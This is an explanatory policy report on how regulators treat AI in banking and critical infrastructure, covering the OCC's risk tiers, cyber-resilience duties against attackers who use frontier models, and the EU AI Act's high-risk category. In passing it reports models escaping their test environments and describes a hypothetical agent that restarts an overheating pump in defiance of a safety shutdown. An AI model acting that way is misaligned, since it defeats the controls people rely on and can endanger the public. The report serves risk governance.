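The drafting model does worse on two factors. Nobody can fully explain why it chose a particular sentence, whereas anyone can explain the payment agent by reading its rule. The model also comes from an outside developer that may change it. But the worst likely result of a bad draft is that an employee has to rewrite it. The payment agent moves money without asking, and the bank may not get the money back. If a fraudster altered the bank details in the supplier file, the agent would still follow its rule, and could pay the fraudster 40 invoices averaging $50,000, or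 $2 million, in one morning.

The payment agent therefore belongs in tier 1 and the drafting model in tier 4. The OCC uses almost the same comparison to explain why a system's sophistication should matter less than its consequences, delegated authority and human oversight. The April guidance covers neither system, because it excludes generative AI and software that only follows fixed rules.

The drafting model's tier depends on what the bank uses it for. If the bank used it to summarise documents for credit memos, it would move up to tier 3, because a lending decision would then rest partly on its summaries. If it sent messages to customers by itself, it would move to tier 2.

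Sophistication still matters, because a frontier model may find a way around its limits, as Anthropic's models did when they got out of their test environments, whereas the payment agent can do only what its programmer wrote. The drafting model's low tier is justified only if the bank's technical barriers hold, which is harder to guarantee with a more capable model. The OCC's attention to permissions and cybersecurity addresses part of this problem, but a bank that replaced its drafting model with a much stronger one would do well to test the barriers again, even if the job stayed the same.

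### The fraud agent

Whether the $60 billion bank's fraud agent falls in tier 1 depends largely on how the bank sets it up. The OCC lists the release of fraud holds in that tier, but it describes the tier as covering systems that act directly and with some autonomy.

Tier 1 is right if the agent releases payments by itself, because an instant payment arrives in seconds and a fraudster can move the money on before anyone notices. Holding a payment is less dangerous because, even though a wrong hold can delay someone's wages or a house purchase, the bank can undo it. The bank could therefore let the agent hold payments freely and restrict only its power to release them.

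Suppose instead that an employee watches the agent and can stop it. Human monitoring is typical of tier 2, but it only helps if there is time to intervene. A ten-minute delay before each release of money would give the employee a chance to catch a bad one. If the money leaves before the employee can act, an examiner would have good reason to keep the agent in tier 1.

The bank could also require a person to approve every release. Tier 2 would then fit better than tier 3, even though the agent would only recommend, because tier 2 includes systems that carry great weight in a decision. Tier 3 seems too low for an agent that reads sensitive financial data and recommends payments that nobody can easily reverse once approved.

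Even tier 2 assumes that employees really review what they approve. If four employees share 2,000 recommended releases a day and each spends seven hours reviewing, they have about 50 seconds for each release, when a proper review takes five minutes. They will probably approve nearly everything. A high approval rate doesn't prove that they aren't reading, because the agent's recommendations may be good. The bank could find out by slipping 100 recommendations it knows are wrong into the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they caught only 20, the lower tier would be hard to defend.

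A bank can also reduce the risk by limiting how much an agent can pay out. If an agent can release at most 50 payments an hour, of up to $1,000 each, the bank can lose no more than $50,000 an hour. If staff notice a fault within two hours, the bank loses at most $100,000. That supports a lower tier for financial impact, although a customer who loses $1,000 may be losing a month's rent.

The bank also uses AI to repair code. The OCC's examples put general code assistance in tier 4 and assistance with changes to internal code or data access in tier 2. A model that writes fixes for the bank's payment software belongs in tier 2, the higher tier. New York's financial regulator said in a May advisory that secure programming may include extra testing and human oversight of AI-written code before it goes live. Crowell & Moring recommends classifying such tools by their permissions and their possible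 effect on live systems.

### Treasury's control list and Singapore's guidelines

A bank that wants something closer to a checklist can use the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the Treasury announced on 18 February 2026 together with a shared AI lexicon. Government and industry developed both in a joint project. The framework lists about 230 control objectives in areas such as model oversight, cybersecurity and operational resilience, according to Vixio's *United States Advances Artificial Intelligence Governance Architecture for Financial Services*.

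A bank does not have to start with all 230 controls. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* explains that a firm first fills in a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. A matrix then shows which controls apply at that stage, and a guidebook and a reference guide help the firm put them in place. A bank that uses AI only to summarise documents should end up with a shorter list than a bank with agents in its payment system.

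The US Treasury framework helps a bank build and check its controls and fill any gaps. The OCC says its own framework is not for that purpose, but it gives a better idea of what an examiner might ask, so a bank could use it to rehearse for an examination. Completing the Treasury's matrix wouldn't prove to the OCC that the fraud agent is safe.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks and insurers, has gone further towards dedicated AI rules. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and agents as well as older models. The final terms may differ, but under the proposal boards and senior management would oversee AI risk, and firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and apply controls throughout a system's life.

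Singapore's proposal would have firms rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Complexity would raise the sophisticated drafting model's rating, but its low impact and the firm's light reliance on it should still keep that rating well below the payment agent's. The two approaches would probably rank most systems in the same order.

The larger difference is that Singapore addresses its guidelines to the institutions themselves, while the OCC addresses its framework to examiners and says it doesn't expect banks to follow it. Breaking a Singaporean guideline isn't an offence, but how well a firm follows it can affect how the authority assesses the firm's risk. A Singaporean bank thus gets a clearer statement of what its supervisor wants, but has less freedom to do something else.

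### Uncertainty and flexibility

American banks have complained about regulatory uncertainty, though they haven't asked for much new regulation. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the White House's science office that unclear regulation was creating barriers. On the same day the American Bankers Association argued that existing rules already covered nearly all the risks of AI. It wanted the agencies to update their outdated model guidance after public comment, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025).

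The April update did not cover generative or agentic AI. An opinion article in American Banker complained, fairly, that this left bankers to work out the hardest questions themselves. It cited a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, a figure that is less alarming than it looks because few businesses used generative AI in 2021. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion article in American Banker, correctly argued that banks still had to deal with the risks, but that doesn't help a bank decide what would be enough.

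Supervisors have good reason to avoid detailed rules. The April guidance came out ten days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so any detailed rules in it would have reflected earlier models. The OCC calls its November framework a "living document" and intends to revise it as the technology changes and as banks and others respond. Detailed rules could also require the same controls at a small bank with a drafting tool as at a large one with agents that handle payments, while examiners can take the difference into account.

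Flexible expectations are harder for smaller banks to work with. JPMorgan can afford a team that talks to examiners all year and learns what satisfies them. A $60 billion bank talks to them less often, so it may keep its agent in a pilot for another year. The OCC seems aware of the problem, since it said in its spring risk report that it was reviewing its expectations so that all its banks, "rather than only a few", could take advantage of AI.

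The November framework shows what examiners may ask, but a bank still doesn't know which answers they will accept. The OCC could help without writing a rule by publishing anonymized examples from examinations, such as a fraud agent whose controls satisfied examiners and one whose controls did not. The bank would also want to know the views of the Federal Reserve, which supervises its parent company and may disagree with the OCC.

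The OCC's framework also asks banks to think about agents that belong to customers, which raise some questions that even flexible supervisors can't settle. If a customer's shopping agent buys the wrong thing or pays a fraudster, the bank's liability under Regulation E depends partly on whether the customer authorised the transfer. Crowell & Moring points out that giving an agent access to an account doesn't by itself answer that question. The customer's instructions and how the agent got access also matter, so two customers with the same agent and the same loss could have different rights against their bank.

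## Duties to withstand cyberattacks aided by frontier models

A bank that keeps AI agents out of its payment system has less to explain about its own models, but criminals can still use other models to attack it. Its duty is operational resilience, which means keeping essential services running through a disruption and restoring them if they fail. Because the duty concerns the service, it applies equally to firms whether or not they use AI.

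UK rules require a building society (a lender that belongs to its customers) to identify its important business services, even if it uses no AI. These are services whose failure could cause customers intolerable harm or threaten the financial system. For each one, the society sets an "impact tolerance", the most disruption it can accept. It might decide, for example, that savers can go without access to their money for 24 hours. Since March 2025 it has had to be able to stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario, whether the cause is a flood, a software fault or an attacker with a frontier model.

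Better models change which attack scenarios are plausible. Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in July that the Bank's approach already assumes disruption will happen, but that frontier AI raises the standard required because attacks can be faster, larger and more complex. Without any change in the rule, a building society that used to rehearse an attack on one system may now have to rehearse an attack on five in one night.

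### The binding law

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms since January 2025. They must manage their technology risks, test their systems and report major incidents. DORA also specifies terms that their contracts with technology suppliers should include (Linklaters, *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*, 2026).

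NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity, covers other essential sectors, such as energy, transport, water and health. Operators must take proportionate security measures and give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Each member state writes the directive into national law, so the details differ. Where DORA and NIS2 overlap, a bank follows DORA.

These laws put the duty on the firm that uses the software. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's life, but it does not fully apply until December 2027. Until then, a bank may have a legal duty to deal with a flaw that the software's manufacturer has no matching duty to repair.

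The UK's resilience rules for finance are also binding. Outside finance, the government wants to update its older cybersecurity regulations through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will not be binding until Parliament passes it. As introduced in November 2025, the bill would extend those regulations to data centres and to companies that run other firms' IT, and would require a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours. Bailey, who still called it a bill in July 2026, was optimistic that it would strengthen critical sectors, including the energy and telecoms networks that banks depend on, if the government implemented it well.

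### The UK joint statement of 15 May

On 15 May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a statement explaining what the existing rules mean for firms that face attackers with frontier models. They said the statement was not meant to introduce new expectations, but a supervisor can use it to judge whether a firm has complied with the resilience rules. The authorities set out steps in five areas.

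**Governance and strategy.** Boards and senior managers should understand the risk well enough to set direction. They should take account of systems that suppliers no longer support when deciding what to spend, and consider whether they have suitable insurance. This part of the statement could be the most expensive for the building society. If the maker of its savings software stopped issuing patches in 2023, the society will not receive a fix when a model finds a flaw.

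**Vulnerabilities.** Firms should be able to sort, rank and fix flaws more quickly, more often and in greater numbers, using automation where appropriate. They should also limit the operational risks of doing so. The authorities did not say how a firm should balance speed against the risk of breaking something.

**Third parties.** A firm should know which outside software it runs, including open-source components, and be ready to fix flaws that others find in it. If someone announces a flaw in a widely used component tonight, a building society needs to know by morning which of its applications contain it. A small firm that buys most of its software will probably gain more from keeping a good inventory than from searching for flaws itself.

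**Protection.** Firms should use access, network and data controls to reduce what an attacker's model can reach. They should also consider automated and AI-enabled defences that work about as fast as the attacks. The building society only has to consider these defences, so it can follow the statement without buying any AI.

**Response and recovery.** Firms should be able to restore services quickly, and the authorities referred them to effective practices published in October 2025.

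Most of this advice is to do ordinary security work faster. It is reasonable because the UK AI Security Institute's first tests of Mythos Preview showed the clearest danger to small, weakly defended systems. The authorities also warned that firms which had neglected basic security would become increasingly exposed.

### The warnings of 7 July

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system but cannot give orders to banks, published a warning on 7 July. Its board had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

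The ESRB is mainly concerned that firms will have less time to install patches before attackers exploit the flaws. A researcher who finds a serious flaw usually gives the software's maker up to 90 days to write a patch before telling the public. Attackers then used to need days or weeks to write an exploit, which gave firms time to install the patch. According to the ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026), frontier models can write an exploit in minutes or hours.

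Attackers can use a frontier model to compare a program's code before and after a patch, work out what the patch repaired, and attack firms that have not installed it. ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes "unpatchable time windows", in which attackers can exploit the flaw before a firm can test and install the patch. If a model needs four hours to produce an exploit and a bank needs two days to test the patch, the bank is exposed for 44 hours even if its staff do everything right.

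The ESRB concluded that no fully effective framework exists for this risk, and acknowledged that there was little data on how the models perform in the real world. Bailey was more cautious about the threat. He shared the UK institute's early doubts about whether the models could succeed against well-defended targets, and added that they still struggled to work reliably and covertly in demanding conditions. The newer Mythos weakens his argument by completing all of the institute's simulations, though these may not reflect real attacks.

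The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) considered three scenarios. In the best scenario, defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them, and the backlog of unfixed flaws stays about the same. In the middle one, large firms improve their defences, but an attack on a shared supplier disrupts several of them at once. In the worst, attackers quickly get better models, the backlog grows sharply and firms install emergency patches before testing them properly.

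All three scenarios involve much more patching, and therefore more mistakes. Bailey concluded that the volume of patches could become a systemic risk even if nobody used the models maliciously. The argument is persuasive because it assumes only that defenders keep finding flaws at the present rate.

The Bank was also considering whether to expect stronger recovery arrangements for the most important systems. One option is a "bare metal rebuild", which means reinstalling everything on blank machines in an isolated environment. Another is a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service. The building society's stand-in might let each saver withdraw £200 a day while staff rebuild the main system.

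### The European Central Bank's request for action plans

On the same day, the European Central Bank (ECB) asked bank chief executives for something more concrete, an action plan by 31 October. Buch (2026), chair of the ECB's supervisory board, made the request in a letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*. The letter went to the 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI powered cyber threats* (2026).

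Each plan had to set out specific measures, with the resources, responsibilities and dates for each. In the short term, Buch wanted banks to protect systems that face the internet, patch faster, improve detection and check that their suppliers could keep up. In the longer term, she wanted them to replace outdated technology and test their recovery arrangements. She also advised them to assume that attackers will get past the outer defences. A bank should therefore divide its network into segments, so that an intruder who takes over a branch printer cannot reach the payment system.

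The letter is based on DORA and creates no new law. But it is more demanding than the UK statement, because each bank had to submit a document by a fixed date and supervisors will monitor the bank's progress. Buch also told banks to address without delay any relevant weaknesses that supervisors had already found.

In return, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September to February 2027 and offered to consider moving some inspections. This is sensible because the staff who answer supervisors' questions about patching are often the ones needed to do it.

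Pape reported in *ECB tells banks* that the deadline also applied to euro-area subsidiaries of large American banks, including JPMorgan and Citi. If a subsidiary shares a network with its parent, its plan would be of limited use unless the parent also protects its own part of the network.

The ECB promised to compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. It does not appear to have published any by early December, five weeks after the deadline. Even a complete set of plans would show only what banks intend to do, so a better measure would be how many days they take to install a critical patch on internet-facing systems, compared with a year earlier.

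### What UK regulators proposed in November

On 19 November the FCA, the Bank of England and its banking supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, proposed more detailed guidance on cyber resilience. Firms can comment until 26 February 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026) noted that the proposals create no new rules but that regulators expect firms to review their arrangements and close any gaps. Firms would use the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework to judge how mature their defences are.

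The guidance would cover banks, insurers, market infrastructure and other firms under the FCA's resilience rules, according to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026). It would not cover UK branches of overseas firms, so it would apply if the $60 billion bank has a London subsidiary but not if it has only a London branch. The law firm also expects supervisors to use the guidance when they judge whether individual senior managers took reasonable steps.

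The proposal now includes recovery from scratch, which the Bank was only considering for certain systems in July. According to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026), firms would have to be able to rebuild critical systems without relying on backups that an attacker may have compromised. The building society should test this before an attack makes it necessary. If rebuilding its savings system takes three days, its 24-hour tolerance is unrealistic unless it has a substitute system to use in the meantime.

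The regulators published separate practices for cyber risks linked to AI. These are not binding (Financial News, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, 2026) and are not open for formal consultation (LBC, *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow*, 2026).

Firms reported 38 cyber incidents to the FCA in October, the second-highest monthly total in five years. That is a small number to infer a trend from, and the total doesn't show how many attackers used AI. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. The survey measures expectations, so it can't confirm that AI has already made attacks worse.

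Tests may provide better evidence. The Bank of England will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 resilience stress test, and authorities planned a December exercise on how they would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that AI agents and open-weight models had become more sophisticated since July.

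The timetable for replacing encryption already looks slow. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers, 26 November) reports that current guidance gives banks until the end of 2031 to move high-priority systems to quantum-resistant cryptography and until 2035 to move the rest. The Bank of England wanted the most important firms to move sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move in the first half of 2027. Banks have far more old systems to convert than AI companies do, but they would be unwise to treat 2031 as a comfortable deadline.

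### What the US order does for defenders

The United States has relied more on offering help than on imposing new requirements. Section 2 of Executive Order 14409, the June order on AI security, assigns tasks to federal agencies but no duties to private companies. The $60 billion bank's binding duty in the United States is still the general one to operate safely and soundly.

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, can issue directives that require civilian federal agencies to fix particular flaws by a certain date. Federal News Network described the order as setting the stage for new directives. These don't bind a private bank but can still be useful to it, because CISA's public list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit gives any security team a sensible place to start.

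CISA's other task is to get cybersecurity tools to small infrastructure operators, which are the right organisations to help because they have the fewest specialists. But if a hospital with two IT employees receives a tool that finds 300 flaws, it still has only those two employees to fix them. Engineers who can install the patches would probably help the hospital more than a better scanner.

The third measure is the Treasury's voluntary AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Suppose five banks use frontier models to check the same open-source component and find the same flaw. Without coordination, the volunteers who maintain the component get five reports, perhaps along with dozens of false alarms. A clearinghouse could send them one confirmed report with a proposed fix and then help distribute the patch. It would have many findings to check. Anthropic said that by 22 May its model had identified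 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software alone.

A clearinghouse would also hold a list of serious unfixed flaws, which attackers would want to steal, so it should let very few people see the details before a patch is ready. There appears to be no public count of the flaws it has handled, so it is hard to tell whether it has sped up repairs.

### More known flaws, and more exploited ones

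By mid-November, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

Defenders face about twice as many exploited flaws as before, even though the percentage of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady. At 1.4%, 50,000 flaws include about 700 that attackers exploit, and 100,000 include about 1,400. But the figures don't show that attackers used AI to exploit them, or that software has become worse. The flaws were already in the code, and more people are now looking for them with better tools.

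The extra work for an ordinary firm is also smaller than the number of flaws suggests. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft bundles many of the fixes into one update, so customers don't have to install 1,400 separate patches, but they do have to test a much larger update.

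Open-source maintainers seem to be under the most strain. Infosecurity Magazine reported on a VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 others that had gone to maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher, since a maintainer can repair a flaw without updating the ledger, but the gap is large enough to support the view that repair is now the slow step.

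### The PHP emergency and the November outages

On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after using OpenAI and Google models to audit the code, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

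By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The episode is good evidence that AI can help defenders find critical flaws in software people have used for decades, but much weaker evidence about attackers. Five days without mass attacks suggests that the ESRB's timetable of a few hours does not apply to every flaw, although quick patching and the restrictions on access may have prevented some attacks. The restrictions also disrupted access to websites that no attacker had damaged.

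Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, according to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

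AI may have contributed indirectly to one of them, the NSA's outage, which the US director of national intelligence attributed to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. If that explanation is correct, the outage is an example of the harm Bailey described in July, in which repairs cause disruption without an attacker. One official's explanation of one outage doesn't show how common this is.

### Patching quickly without breaking things

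A patch changes a working system and sometimes breaks it. The best-known example is from July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent customers around the world a faulty update that was meant to protect them. The ESRB cites estimates that the update cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

The Bank of England lists the steps needed to patch a flaw: staff check that the flaw is real, assess how serious it is, find the affected systems, assign the work, make the fix, test it and put it into live use. The ESRB warns that if too many critical patches arrive at once, a financial firm may have to choose between staying exposed and testing less.

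Suppose the building society normally receives 20 urgent patches a month, and its staff can fully test and install 25. If the number of patches doubles to 40 and staff still test each one in full, the backlog grows by 15 a month and reaches 90 after six months. A new patch would then wait more than three and a half months, while an attacker might need only a few hours to exploit the flaw.

If staff halve the testing time, they can install up to 50 patches a month and clear the backlog. But if the share of patches that cause an outage rose from 1% to 3% as a result, the building society would go from 0.2 such outages a month to 1.2. Hiring enough people to test all 40 monthly patches properly would keep the failure rate at 1%, but there would still be twice as many outages as before because there are twice as many patches.

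Buch's advice to start with the most exposed systems helps. If 15 of the 40 patches are for internet-facing systems, staff can test and install those first, then use the remaining capacity for ten internal ones. The backlog still grows by 15 a month, but only on internal systems, which are harder to reach if the network is properly divided. This compromise is reasonable for a while, but the ESRB points out that attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so a long backlog of internal flaws becomes dangerous too.

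The building society can also make each failure less harmful. It could install a lightly tested patch on 5% of its servers, wait an hour and continue only if nothing breaks. It would still have 1.2 failures a month, but if each affected only 5% of customers, the total harm would equal 0.06 full outages a month, down from 0.2 before the number of patches doubled. The calculation assumes that faults appear within the first hour and that the system can run two versions at once, as a website often can. A single central ledger of savings may not be able to, so staff might instead switch off the vulnerable function while they finish a full test.

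Some emergencies leave no time even for that. A&O Shearman describes attacks in which AI agents steal passwords and keys and try them in many places at once, so the firm has to cancel them faster than the agents can use them. Cancelling passwords and keys, or taking systems offline, can stop services that customers need. If the building society closes online banking for 30 hours to remove an intruder, it exceeds its 24-hour tolerance even if no saver loses money. Its managers may therefore hesitate when they most need to act. The UK regulators could reduce this hesitation by explaining in the final guidance how they will treat a firm that shuts down a service for good reason, and what they will expect it to have prepared.

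## AI inside power, water and transport systems

An operator's own AI can cause an outage even if no attacker gets in. The EU has a legal category for AI that affects the physical safety of essential services, and operators that use it will have duties from December 2027. The United States has no matching category and relies on voluntary guidance and older rules for each sector, which are strict for the high-voltage grid but limited for small water utilities. Neither approach depends on how advanced the AI is, so a small forecasting program and an agent built on a frontier model come under the same rules.

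### The EU's high-risk category

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its supplier intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, counts a component as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them.

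SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says the second route can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. A tool that sets pump speeds to save electricity might qualify if a fault in it could burst a water main. The amended Act excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as efficiency and automation. But according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

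The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, are narrower. They would classify an AI system in critical infrastructure as high risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. The draft lists six ways to do this, including detecting dangerous conditions, preventing harm and supervising another safety system. Under the draft, companies should also consider whether an independent backup would prevent the harm anyway.

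The draft also requires the operator to be a "critical entity" that a member state has designated under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that the same system would fall outside the category if an undesignated company used it. This spares small operators some paperwork, but an AI system that adds too much of a treatment chemical to drinking water is as dangerous to each person who drinks it in a town of 8,000 as in a city.

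The guidelines will not bind the courts, and the Commission wrote the draft before the new definition took effect. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, a final version was expected by the end of 2026, and critics found even the Act's earlier definition too narrow because it could leave out AI that manages customers' demand for electricity. Until the final version appears, an operator would be unwise to rely on the draft where a failure could clearly hurt someone.

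Whether AI in transport counts as high-risk depends on how it is used. Under the draft, AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while AI that only analyses traffic flow is not. A real-time translation tool that lets a control centre talk to drivers is also high-risk, because a misunderstanding could cause an accident. A company could therefore use a frontier model to translate its press releases without taking on any of these duties, but it would take them on if it used the same model to translate between its control room and drivers.

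The AI Act largely leaves the detailed requirements for AI in trains and aircraft to those sectors' own safety laws, which are to add equivalent requirements over time.

### What EU operators must do, and from when

The duties for critical infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026. The July amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Operators already have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

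Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the coming duties for network operators as proper technical and organisational measures, qualified staff to supervise the AI, incident reports and records. Article 26 of the Act sets most of these out:

- The operator must follow the supplier's instructions and make sure that any input data it controls suits the task.
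- It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.
- It must monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and tell the supplier and the national authority.
- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.
- It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the supplier and then to the authority.

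A grid company that connects a frontier model to its control software can be the provider, like the hospital group that builds its own letter-writing system. It then has a manufacturer's heavier duties, such as risk management, testing and technical documentation.

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents has a gap, because it covers disruption of critical infrastructure only if the disruption is "serious and irreversible". If a switching error blacked out 200,000 homes for six hours, the operator could argue that the disruption was reversible because the power came back. The operator would still have to report the incident under the Act if it killed or seriously harmed someone or seriously damaged property, and NIS2 would probably require an early warning in any case.

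The high-risk rules apply to a system put on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption covers the whole product line, so an operator could buy a new copy in 2029 of a system first sold in November 2027 and have no duties under these rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes, a deadline that should apply to many municipal utilities.

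This is convenient for equipment that stays the same for 20 years, but harder to apply to a system built on a frontier model, because the supplier may replace the model twice a year. The amendment does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change in design. If it counts, suppliers will have a reason to keep an old model in service even when a newer one is safer.

### What binds American operators

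NIST, the US standards institute, is writing a profile of its AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure. A profile applies the general framework to one field. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the plan on 7 April. The profile is meant to help operators choose risk-management practices and tell their suppliers what they need from an AI system.

For physical systems, the note calls for predictable behaviour, for systems that "degrade gracefully" when conditions worsen, and for fail-safe operation, so that a failure leaves equipment in a safe state. Predictable behaviour is hard to get from a language model. An operator might meet this requirement by letting the model choose only among a few switching plans that engineers have already tested.

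The framework is voluntary, so the profile will be too. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page announced the concept note and said the agency was revising the framework itself. An operator that wants to use the profile in a contract will have to wait for a finished text.

The power grid has its own binding rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, which become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. A violation can cost more than $1 million a day. The standards cover the high-voltage system but generally not the local lines that bring power to homes, which state regulators oversee.

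The standards do not appear to contain rules specific to AI, but many apply to AI as they would to other software. Their cybersecurity rules cover equipment that could harm the grid within 15 minutes if it failed or someone misused it. At the more important sites, the operator must control who can access that equipment, keep records of changes and manage patches. Separate standards require certified staff at the real-time control desks.

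The cybersecurity standards protect the grid better from tampering than from wrong AI recommendations. An examiner can check who had access to an AI system and when staff last updated it, but the standards set no limit on how often its recommendations may be wrong. They are also awkward to apply to a frontier model on a developer's servers, because they suit equipment that the operator owns and can isolate.

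The patching rule also looks slow, given that frontier models can write an exploit in hours. An operator has to check for new security patches every 35 days, and then has another 35 days to install them or write a plan to reduce the risk, so it can comply while leaving a known flaw open for 70 days.

Other sectors have fewer cybersecurity rules. The Transportation Security Administration has issued binding cybersecurity directives to major railways and pipelines, but no similar federal programme covers city traffic lights. In water, a 2018 law requires utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess risks to their electronic systems and certify the assessment to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The law does not prescribe particular defences, and about four in five community water systems fall below its size threshold. In 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in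 their regular inspections of water systems, but withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water associations sued. Some states have added their own rules.

### Guidance on AI in industrial control

Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, such as the controller that opens a valve. An error there can injure someone, which an error in a billing system is unlikely to do. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, issued joint advice on using AI in this equipment. The advice, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), creates no legal duties.

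The guide sets out four principles for owners and operators, according to HSToday's *CISA and Partners Issue Joint Guide to Advance Secure Integration of AI*. Operators should understand the risks of AI, decide whether the job needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The second principle deserves more attention than it usually gets. If a float switch can stop a tank from overflowing, using an AI model for the same job adds cost and new ways to fail.

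Ordinary software tests can easily miss two of the risks that CISA and its partners name. The first is drift. A model that learned how a pump behaved when new will make worse predictions as the pump wears out, even if nobody changes the software. The second is that AI may bypass a safety process. For example, an agent told to keep water flowing might restart a pump that had shut down because it was overheating.

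### One grid model at three levels of autonomy

Suppose a company runs high-voltage grids in an EU country and in the United States, and the EU country has designated it a critical entity. The company buys an AI system and considers using it to forecast demand, to recommend switching (opening and closing circuit breakers to reroute power), or to do the switching itself.

| Use | EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | US rules |
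|---|---|---|
| Forecasts demand | Probably not high-risk | Planning standards apply to the operator, whatever tool it uses |
| Recommends switching | Probably high-risk, though the draft examples conflict | A certified person decides; cybersecurity standards apply if misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes |
| Carries out switching | Almost certainly high-risk | Cybersecurity standards apply; certified staff remain in charge; rules for automatic schemes may apply |

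**Forecasting.** The Commission's draft excludes demand forecasting from the category when other systems handle safety. If the forecast is 9,000 megawatts and demand turns out 5% higher, the grid is 450 megawatts short, which a reserve of 600 megawatts would cover. The draft also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances every 15 minutes, even though it accepts that a bad one can affect the stability of the grid. That exclusion is defensible only while reserves and protective equipment prevent a wrong forecast from leading to an injury.

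The draft is hard to follow on AI that recommends actions. It classes AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or shutdown as high-risk, but not AI that warns of a coming outage so that a controller can switch loads, because it treats the warning system as one precaution among several. A switching recommendation could fit either description. Bayern Innovativ counts systems for switching operations as high-risk, which is the safer reading because a wrong instruction could send current into a line that a repair crew is touching.

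The Act also exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure. A company that buys a system for its switching advice would struggle to argue that the advice has no influence.

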